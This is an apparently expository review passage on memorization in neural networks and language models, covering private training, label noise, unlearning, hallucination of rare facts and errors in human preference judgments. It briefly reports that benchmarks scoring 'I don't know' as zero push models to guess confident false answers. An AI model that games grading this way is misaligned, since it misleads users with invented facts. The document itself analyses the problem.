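A designer can reduce the loss by pretraining a network on public pictures and using the private data only to adapt it. In the terms of Corollary 4.6, pretraining raises $p_i$, because the network can already guess many labels. But Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, point out that the public and private datasets in tests of this method often look alike, as when researchers pretrain on ImageNet and adapt to CIFAR-10. Medical images are a more realistic private task, and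 public collections may contain few pictures like them. They therefore propose chest X-rays and retinal photographs as benchmarks, with separate rankings according to the public data used. They also want to track models that classify the test pictures without any private training data. Such a model has $\varepsilon=0$ and memorizes none of the private labels, so it can learn about a rare disease only from the public data.

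### Which examples private and pruned networks lose

Feldman reports that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that private training reduced accuracy more for less well represented groups, as his theory would suggest. He also describes a 2019 study by Carlini and colleagues, which took examples that a non-private model classified correctly and looked for the strictest privacy level at which a model still got each one right. The examples that needed the loosest privacy were outliers or atypical, such as oddly written 3s and unusual pictures of planes. This measure also agreed well with people's judgments of how typical each example was.

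These studies show that private models lose rare examples. They don't show how many wrong labels the models reject in exchange.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* explains mathematically why a two-layer network loses accuracy on the long tail under private training. It models each input as a part shared by the whole class plus noise that is partly structured by class. Training gradually aligns the network with the noise in individual examples. Gradient clipping slows this alignment, and the noise added to the gradients disrupts it. The paper concludes that the privately trained network's error is significantly larger on the long tail than on the full distribution.

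The theorem defines the tail as the inputs whose noise part strongly activates a network trained without privacy. Memorized noise patterns help most on these inputs, so one would expect a network that cannot memorize such patterns to do worse there. The theorem is better evidence for how clipping and added noise suppress memorization than for how many natural examples they affect.

Pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parameters, seems to have a similar effect. Feldman reports that two 2020 studies by Hooker and colleagues found that compression reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others, and that errors rise most on atypical examples. He attributes this to limited capacity. Fitting a label that the other data do not predict takes extra capacity, so a network with less of it fails to fit such labels first. This explanation applies equally to correct and wrong labels.

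### Regularizers and random labels

Arpit and colleagues (2017) reported results that seem to contradict the theory. They found that some regularizers greatly reduce a network's ability to fit random labels without much loss of accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorization.

Feldman replies that most of their networks still memorized real labels. With almost all the regularizers, training accuracy on the true labels was still nearly perfect, while test accuracy was at most 78%. Because the generalization gap equals the average memorization score, those networks had an average score of roughly 0.2 or more. Only two regularizers, both of which corrupted the inputs, kept the networks from fitting all the training data, and training accuracy was still about 97%. Those were also the only two for which test accuracy was clearly lower when the networks were less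 able to fit random labels.

The first part of the reply is convincing. A network must memorize every example to fit random labels but only some to fit real ones, so a regularizer can make random labels impossible to fit while leaving enough capacity for real ones. The second part relies on only two regularizers, which is weak evidence that memorizing less caused the lower accuracy. A fair test of the theory needs a constraint strong enough to stop networks from fitting unusual real labels.

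Becker and colleagues tested a penalty that discourages a network from retaining details of individual pictures, using ImageNet with wrong labels on 10% of the training pictures. As they strengthened the penalty, the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels but still fitted most of the intact ones, and accuracy on new pictures rose substantially. Accuracy peaked at a setting that sharply reduced the fitting of wrong labels.

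The penalty seems to have mainly kept the network from fitting wrong labels, even though it was applied without information about which labels were right. This is probably because ImageNet has more than a thousand pictures per class on average, so most pictures with randomly corrupted labels had many correctly labeled neighbors. The network could predict most of the intact labels from other pictures but had to memorize the wrong ones.

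A network can also have high accuracy on intact labels while failing on rare ones. With 10% noise, about 1.15 million labels are intact. If the network failed only on 35,000 rare ones, its accuracy on intact labels would still be 97%.

The penalized network failed to learn the rarest classes on the long-tailed version of ImageNet, which had no added noise. Becker and colleagues used the same penalty strength there that gave the best accuracy on the noisy data. The datasets differ in size and the training runs in length, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the penalty strength that gives the best average accuracy may also keep a network from learning rare classes. Settling the question would take one dataset with both wrong labels and rare classes, and separate accuracy figures for each.

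In the same noisy setting, ordinary regularizers had much the same benefit. Label smoothing (which trains the network toward slightly less certain answers), dropout and weight decay all made the network fit fewer wrong labels and improved test accuracy to a similar degree. Strong weight decay cut training accuracy on the wrong labels to nearly zero. Early stopping also limits memorization by ending training before the network fits the wrong labels, but it excludes rare examples that the network would learn late.

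When Becker and colleagues penalized only the last of the network's 12 blocks, blocks 2 to 6 retained more detail about individual pictures than before. When they penalized all 12, retention fell in every block, but test accuracy no longer improved. They suggest that the early blocks need some details of individual pictures even if the network never uses those details to memorize a label.

### Looking for memorization inside the network

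If a network stored memorized labels in one place, a designer could remove that part and leave the rest alone. Earlier researchers had suggested that networks store them in the last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested this idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN after changing 10% of the labels to random wrong ones.

The mislabeled examples made up a tenth of the data but contributed about as much to the total gradient as all the other examples together, in every layer. For most of the period in which the network fitted the wrong labels, the average gradients of the mislabeled and clean examples pointed in nearly opposite directions.

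Next they reset one layer of a fully trained network to its state at an earlier point in training. Doing this to the last layers barely affected the fit to wrong labels. The layers that mattered most differed between network designs but were much the same for wrong and right labels.

In their third experiment, they reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only clean examples, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled examples their wrong labels, so the other layers must already have held enough information to produce those labels.

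Maini and colleagues repeated the three experiments on correctly labeled atypical examples, chosen for their low consistency scores, and got similar results. The total gradient of these examples was similar to that of the far more numerous typical ones, and no small group of layers stored them. So the layer in which a network stores a label can't be used to tell whether the label is wrong or just rare. The large per-example gradients may also explain why DP-SGD loses rare examples, since clipping shortens large gradients most. Clipping should affect mislabeled examples in about the same way.

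Individual neurons looked more promising. Maini and colleagues switched off the most important neurons for a given example (whole channels, in convolutional layers) one after another until the network's prediction changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabeled example and 15.7 for a clean one. As a detector of mislabeled examples, the count had an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 0.93 for second-split forgetting. But most of the clean examples are easy, so the comparison doesn't show that a network needs more neurons for a rare correct label than for a wrong one.

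### Giving each example its own neurons

Maini and colleagues then designed a way to force memorization into known places, which they call example-tied dropout:

1. Reserve a fixed share of the neurons in each layer, and keep them active for every training example.
2. Assign each example a small share of the remaining neurons, and activate those only when the network trains on that example.
3. After training, switch off all the neurons that belong to particular examples.

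The reserved neurons train on every example and should learn what the examples have in common. An example's own neurons can store what is specific to it. The table shows accuracy with the example-specific neurons on and off, again with 10% of labels wrong. For the mislabeled examples, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label.

| Dataset | Correctly labeled training examples, on → off | Mislabeled training examples, on → off | Test examples, on → off |
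|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Standard dropout and sparsity did not have this effect. With standard dropout at a matching rate, the network still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels, and a sparse network with 40% of the parameters fitted 99.8%. A smaller network therefore does not necessarily memorize less.

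The percentages for CIFAR-10 make the method look more selective than it is. Of 50,000 training labels, 5,000 were wrong. Switching off the example-specific neurons made the network forget roughly 4,800 wrong labels and roughly 4,100 correct ones. On MNIST, where nearly every digit resembles many others, the network forgot roughly 6,000 wrong labels and only about 430 correct ones.

Maini and colleagues looked at the supposedly clean examples that the network forgot. Most were mislabeled in the original dataset, were ambiguous, or were exceptional images, such as the kiwis, that the network had to memorize to classify correctly. Test accuracy still rose on all three datasets, presumably because the gain on common kinds outweighed the loss on rare ones. Maini and colleagues do not report test accuracy on rare kinds separately.

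Some of the loss is avoidable. Reserving 60% of the neurons in each layer for shared use instead of 10%, with 20% for each example's own use, raised accuracy on correctly labeled training examples from 86.9% to 95.0%. Agreement with the wrong labels rose only from 2.8% to 6.9%. On CIFAR-10, this means the network learned about 3,600 more correct labels and about 200 more wrong ones. Evidently, many of the lost correct labels were not on singletons, and the network only needed more shared capacity to learn them. About 2,250 correct labels remained lost at that setting.

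### Removing examples after training

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained network without retraining from scratch. People may want this when someone asks a company to delete their data or when some labels turn out to be wrong. Ideally, the resulting network behaves as if it had never trained on those examples.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested whether memorization makes unlearning harder. They chose three sets of training images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: the 3,000 with the lowest memorization scores, the 3,000 with the highest and the 3,000 closest to 0.5. They compared each unlearned network with one retrained without those images. The score is the product of three terms, one each for the removed images, the remaining training images and the test set. Each term is 1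 minus the difference between the two networks' accuracy, so networks with equal accuracy on all three sets score 1.

For most methods, the match was worse for more heavily memorized images. Images with low memorization scores are easy because a network that never saw them would still classify them correctly, so doing nothing works well.

Methods that retrain the network toward random new labels, by contrast, worked best on highly memorized images. They worked badly on the others, where they made the network forget labels that it could have inferred from the remaining data. These methods also did especially badly when the network's representations of the images to remove were closely mixed with those of the rest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forcing a wrong answer on one image also changes the answers on its neighbors.

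They therefore grouped the images to be removed according to memorization score and chose a method for each group. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixed scores, continued training on the remaining data scored 0.849. They scored 0.965 by leaving the least memorized images alone, using continued training for the middle group and relabeling the most memorized. Grouping by a substitute score, based on the network's confidence during training, worked about as well.

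Zhao and colleagues selected images by memorization score, not by whether their labels were wrong, so the most memorized group includes both mislabeled images and rare correct ones. Forgetting either kind also counts as success under their measure. But a network that has fully unlearned the kiwi photograph recognizes kiwis no better than one that never saw it.

Unlearning is a quicker way to discard examples once someone has chosen them, but it carries the same risk for labels that have no correct neighbors.

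## Rare facts and wrong judgments in language models

A language model generates text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It trains on unlabeled passages, where the next word at each position serves as the label. A name, date or misprint that occurs once in the training text therefore raises the same problem as the kiwi and the hedgehog. But the model may have to store much more, because a passage contains hundreds of next words that might be useful later, while the kiwi's picture has only one label.

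### When a model must store a whole example

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some simple tasks, every sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

The first task is a simplified form of text prediction. Each subpopulation has its own hidden string of $d$ random binary symbols. A training example consists of the subpopulation's name, a copy of the string up to a random point, and the next symbol as the label. The copy may contain a few random errors. A new example stops at a different random point. If it stops earlier than the training example did, the symbol to predict is inside the training example. Any of the symbols there could be the one needed, so the learner has to keep them all.

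For one training example without copying errors, the model must store at least

$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1-h(2\epsilon)\bigr)\ \text{bits},$$

where $(d+1)/2$ is the average length of the example, $\epsilon$ is the learner's excess error, and $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. With strings of 1,000 symbols, an average example has about 500. A learner within one percentage point of the best possible error must store at least 430 bits about it, and a learner within five points at least 266. The bound reaches zero at 25 points, which is about how much worse a learner does if it stores nothing and always guesses.

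If the copy contains errors, the learner has to store them too. A single copy doesn't show which symbols are wrong, and each symbol is more likely to be right than wrong, so the best policy is to keep every symbol. Feldman's argument for fitting a singleton's doubtful label applies here to each symbol in the passage.

The second task is to name the cluster that an example comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 clusters with one training example each, and every example has 10,000 yes-or-no features. Each cluster fixes 500 of the features, and the others are random. A new example agrees with the training example from its own cluster on the 500 fixed features and about half of the rest, or about 5,250 in all. It agrees with an unrelated example on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A model that has stored every feature can therefore identify the right cluster. If it has stored only 1,000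 of them, the average numbers of matches are 525 and 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, and dozens of unrelated clusters will match at least as well by chance.

A learner that knew which features each cluster fixes could store only 30 of them, because an unrelated example has about one chance in a billion of matching all 30. That takes roughly 430 bits per cluster, instead of the 10,000 needed when the learner doesn't know which features matter.

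Brown and colleagues assume that the subpopulations are unrelated, which they acknowledge is a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner can't tell which are which. Their theorems show that the model contains the information, but not that anyone can extract it. In experiments on artificial data, however, attackers who could only query the trained classifiers recovered on average more than 97% of the singletons' bits.

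### More examples, less to store

In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Guy Kornowski and Xin Lyu studied what happens when a learner has more than one example from a cluster. The learner has to decide whether a new point belongs to a given cluster or to the background. They make the examples in a cluster so weakly similar that one is just enough for an accurate answer.

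The proof uses the weak connection between the training examples and the new example, since the model can learn about the new one only through them. When the points follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with $d$ features and the cluster has $n$ training examples, at most about $n/d$ of the information the model stores about the training data is also about the new example. An accurate answer requires a roughly fixed amount of information about the new example, so the model has to store on the order of $d/n$ bits.

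A simple method nearly achieves this by averaging the $n$ examples and keeping only about $d/n$ coordinates of the average. The average has less random variation than any single example, so fewer coordinates are enough.

How fast the storage requirement falls depends on the kind of cluster. The table gives the amount the model must store relative to a cluster with one example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is for clusters that fix some features and leave the others random, as in the task of Brown and colleagues. Its rule holds only while $n$ is small compared with $\log d$.

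| Training examples from the cluster | Gaussian clusters, $d/n$ | Clusters with fixed features, $d/2^{2n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.4% |

The last column falls quickly because the learner can discard any feature that differs between examples, and a random feature agrees across five examples only one time in 16. A third case resembles the Gaussian one but has binary features. Its requirement falls like $d/n$ up to about $\sqrt d$ examples and practically disappears beyond about $\sqrt d\log d$. With 10,000 features, those thresholds are around 100 and 900 examples.

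On this analysis, a model may have to store a lot about a subpopulation's examples even when two or three of them are enough to predict the subpopulation's label.

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu argue that their clusters also occur in language modeling. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), so it is a classifier with a great many classes. It represents similar contexts as nearby points, which usually have the same next token, so its data look like a mixture of clusters. Many of these clusters are rare, so to predict well, the model must recognize new members from only a few examples.

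The first and third steps of the argument are solid. The second is weaker because a language model learns its representation from the same text, and a good representation could make the members of a rare cluster much more alike than the theory assumes, so the model would need to store less. Proponents of the theory concede that real clusters depend strongly on the representation and may not have a simple form. The theory therefore makes it plausible that accurate language models must store much of their rare text, but it doesn't show how much any actual model must store.

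### Facts that appear once

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be inferred from other text, so a model can give them correctly only by memorizing them or by a lucky guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect such facts with hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. They define the singleton rate as the share of training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training data. If 20% of birthday statements are singletons, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

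The argument is about birthdays that never appeared in training, and doesn't claim that the model gets the singleton birthdays wrong. By a result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of singletons in a sample estimates the probability that the next draw will be something new. In the Zipf example, about 17% of the training pictures are singletons, and about 17% of new pictures show kinds that never appeared in training. Similarly, a model that reproduces the frequencies of its training text will state birthdays it never saw in training with a probability roughly equal to the share of singletons among the birthdays in that text. Since there are 365 possible dates, nearly all of those statements will be false.

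Memorizing every birthday seen once doesn't remove these errors. In Feldman's terms, they belong to the optimal error.

The theorem covers facts with random answers. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{singleton rate}-\frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta .$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $|\mathcal E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and $\delta=0$, the bound is about 18%. With one million examples it is below 8%, because the third term alone subtracts about 12 percentage points. The bound therefore supports the simple rule that the error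 is at least the singleton rate only when the dataset is very large.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent facts that usually appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Language models are known for inventing references, so rarity can't be the only cause.

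Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between rare facts and false output by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. These models predict each item only from the one before it. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Models this simple can also produce a false record by joining the start of one true record to the end of another, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

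They then fine-tuned four older language models on artificial biographies. In the smallest model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. The same schedule increased false statements in two GPT-2 models, but repetition early in training reduced false statements in those models by 8 to 10%.

The proposed explanation is that repetition makes a model generate the repeated facts more often and uncertain ones less often. If so, the model makes fewer false statements without learning more. Prompted recall stayed about the same after the repetition but kept improving slowly in the model trained normally. Repetition also adds no evidence that a fact is true. If a repeated biography has a misprinted date, ten copies make the model more confident in the wrong date.

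Models also seem to have trouble distinguishing a rare thing from one that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests language models on nonexistent concepts and reports that the models behave much as they do on rare real ones.

### What abstaining can and cannot do

A language model can avoid inventing a birthday by answering "I don't know", just as a classifier can decline to label a singleton. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers this way makes no errors but fails at the purpose of pretraining, which is to match the frequencies of the text. Later training could teach a model to decline only when it is uncertain, but they argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

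On 10,000 questions about birthdays that never appeared in training, a model that guesses will get about 27 right and make about 9,973 false statements. If each correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, it scores about 27, while a model that always answers "I don't know" scores 0.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. This is equivalent to the earlier rule for classifiers, where declining has a loss of $1-t$ and a mistake has a loss of 1. At $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the model that guesses birthdays scores about −89,700.

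This would reward a model for separating what it has learned from what it hasn't, but a model can also learn a false statement. The theorem assumes error-free training data. Kalai and colleagues note that real datasets contain many factual errors, which models repeat, so error rates may be higher than the bound.

Suppose that 2% of the birthdays stated only once in the training data are misprints, and that nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones. A well-calibrated model would be 98% sure of each date. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it should state all of them, including the misprints. With a threshold of 0.99, it should state none of them, withholding 49 correct dates for every misprint it avoids.

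### Removing memorized text from a trained model

Memorized text can be useless to a model's users, so several groups have tried to remove it while leaving the model's other abilities intact. They usually test for memorization by checking whether the model can recite a passage. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), for example, counts a passage as memorized if the model, given its first $k$ tokens, reproduces the next $k$ exactly.

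Reciting a passage is different from knowing the facts in it. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports experiments that trained language models on documents about fictional events. Structured lists of the facts improved the models' answers to questions least, and more varied documents improved them more. Different conditions may favor recitation and learning facts, so a method might in principle remove one and keep the other.

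Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, measured what else disappears. Their method uses the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, whereas the single-example curvature scores described earlier concern changes to the input. For one memorized passage, the loss rises sharply when the weights change in certain directions. These directions differ between passages, so each looks almost flat when the loss is averaged over many passages, while directions that many passages share stay curved.

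Merullo and colleagues computed this average over about 20 million tokens, split the weights into components by curvature, and removed the flattest components from three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model reproduced from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of memorized historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which trains the model on a list of passages to forget, did about as well on the first set, but the model still reproduced 60% of the quotations.

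They then compared the edited model with the original on other tasks.

| Task | Share of the original score that the edited model kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit preserved the model's reasoning but impaired its factual recall. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

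Accuracy fell most on the rarest facts. It changed by a few points at most on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the least common, such as a company's chief executive. Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations using a proxy for frequency from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the ordering is approximate, but the contrast is large.

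The same edit reduced an image network's agreement with random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, after the network had been trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized. The network then gave the true label for 66.5% of the pictures with random labels, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, though a network trained on intact labels reached 77.2%.

In the image network the edit mostly removed errors, but in the language model it removed rare knowledge as well. Much of the difference comes from the training data. Most of the mislabeled pictures had many correctly labeled neighbors, whereas a model can't infer who runs a particular company from the rest of a text collection. Low curvature marks weights that few examples use, whether those weights store something true or false.

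### Storing memorized text in its own neurons

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) argue in *Memorization Sinks* that removing memorized text after training is too late. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two methods to look for the neurons responsible for the memorized text, and switched those neurons off. Removing the memorized stories harmed the models' general ability more than removing the random strings did. One of the methods removed the random strings easily but the stories only with difficulty.

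They also prove, for a simplified network, that ordinary training tends to store a natural sequence in the same features that serve general language use. An odd string has less in common with other text, so it is easier to remove than a false but well-written sentence.

Their alternative adapts example-tied dropout to text by giving each repeated passage its own neurons, as the original method did for each picture. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, this closed more than half the gap in loss between repeated and new passages. Loss on held-out text matched that of ordinary training. The method requires knowing which training sequences are copies of the same passage, although it still worked with errors in up to 10% of these identifications.

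Matching loss on held-out text is a good result, but it doesn't show that the model kept rare facts, because a model can forget the names of thousands of chief executives with hardly any effect on its average loss. The experiment also concerns passages that appear many times, and separating those from general ability is a different problem from separating a true statement that appears once from a false one.

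Separate storage can also protect rare knowledge. The model in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) has a shared core and a large bank of extra parameters, and it uses only a small part of the bank for any given text. Training updates the most specialized parts least often and with similar content each time, so later text is less likely to overwrite the knowledge stored in them. Performance rose steadily with the size of the bank. Separate storage would equally protect false statements about rare subjects.

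### Isolated and repeated errors in human judgments

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on human judgments. Commonly, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This preference is the label, and training makes the model favor answers like the chosen one.

Feldman's argument also applies to isolated judgments between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose judges are right on 75% of 1,000 questions that resemble nothing else in the data. A learner that fits every judgment gets 750 right, and one that ignores them and guesses gets about 500. Detecting wrong judgments helps more here than it did with ten classes, because ruling out the wrong answer leaves only the correct one. A perfect detector would raise the number of correct preferences from 750 to 1,000.

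Many disagreements have no correct answer. For example, one reader may want a short reply and another a long one. The theory assumes a single true label for each subpopulation, so it does not apply in those cases.

Long-tail theory also doesn't cover errors that judges repeat. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comparisons concern the dose of a certain medicine. In 160 of them, judges without medical training chose a fluent answer with the wrong dose, and in the other 40, pharmacists chose the right one. The 160 errors form a subpopulation. A model can learn from them that the fluent answer is better, and removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has a memorization score near zero. The 40 correct judgments contradict their neighbors, so they have high loss and high memorization scores. A model that went on to train on the others would quickly forget them.

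Every signal that detects a sparrow labeled "fish" would therefore also flag the pharmacists' correct judgments. Removing the judgments most at odds with the rest would leave 160 comparisons on the subject, all of them wrong. Relabeling those judgments to match the majority would make all 200 wrong. As with the malamutes that annotators called huskies, the data alone can't show that the common answer is wrong.

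Collecting more judgments helps only if most judges are right about the question. If each is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of nine 90%. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 27%.

Benchmark grading can teach a model the wrong rule by repeating the same judgment. When nine of ten benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a false answer, a developer who trains models to do well on them will teach the models to guess. A search for odd labels would not find this error, because most of the benchmarks share it.

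Human judgments can also correct errors that are common in the training text. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This can work when the judges don't believe the misconception, or when they follow instructions that don't repeat it.

In the medicine example, knowing who made each choice would help. If the same 40 people were also more accurate on medical questions with known answers, that would be a reason to trust them over the other 160. Without that information, a filter can use only the disagreement, and where errors are rare, most of the judgments it flags may be correct.

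Merullo and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues did not train on preference data, and Miao and Kearns worked with facts, so none of them measured whether filtering or relabeling disagreements loses correct minority judgments. Measuring this would require comparisons checked by experts, with separate results for the questions that most ordinary judges got wrong. Agreement with a fresh sample of ordinary judgments would be misleading because, if the sample had the same mix of judges, a model that always preferred the wrong dose would agree with 80% of the judgments about the medicine, while one that always preferred the right dose would agree with 20%.
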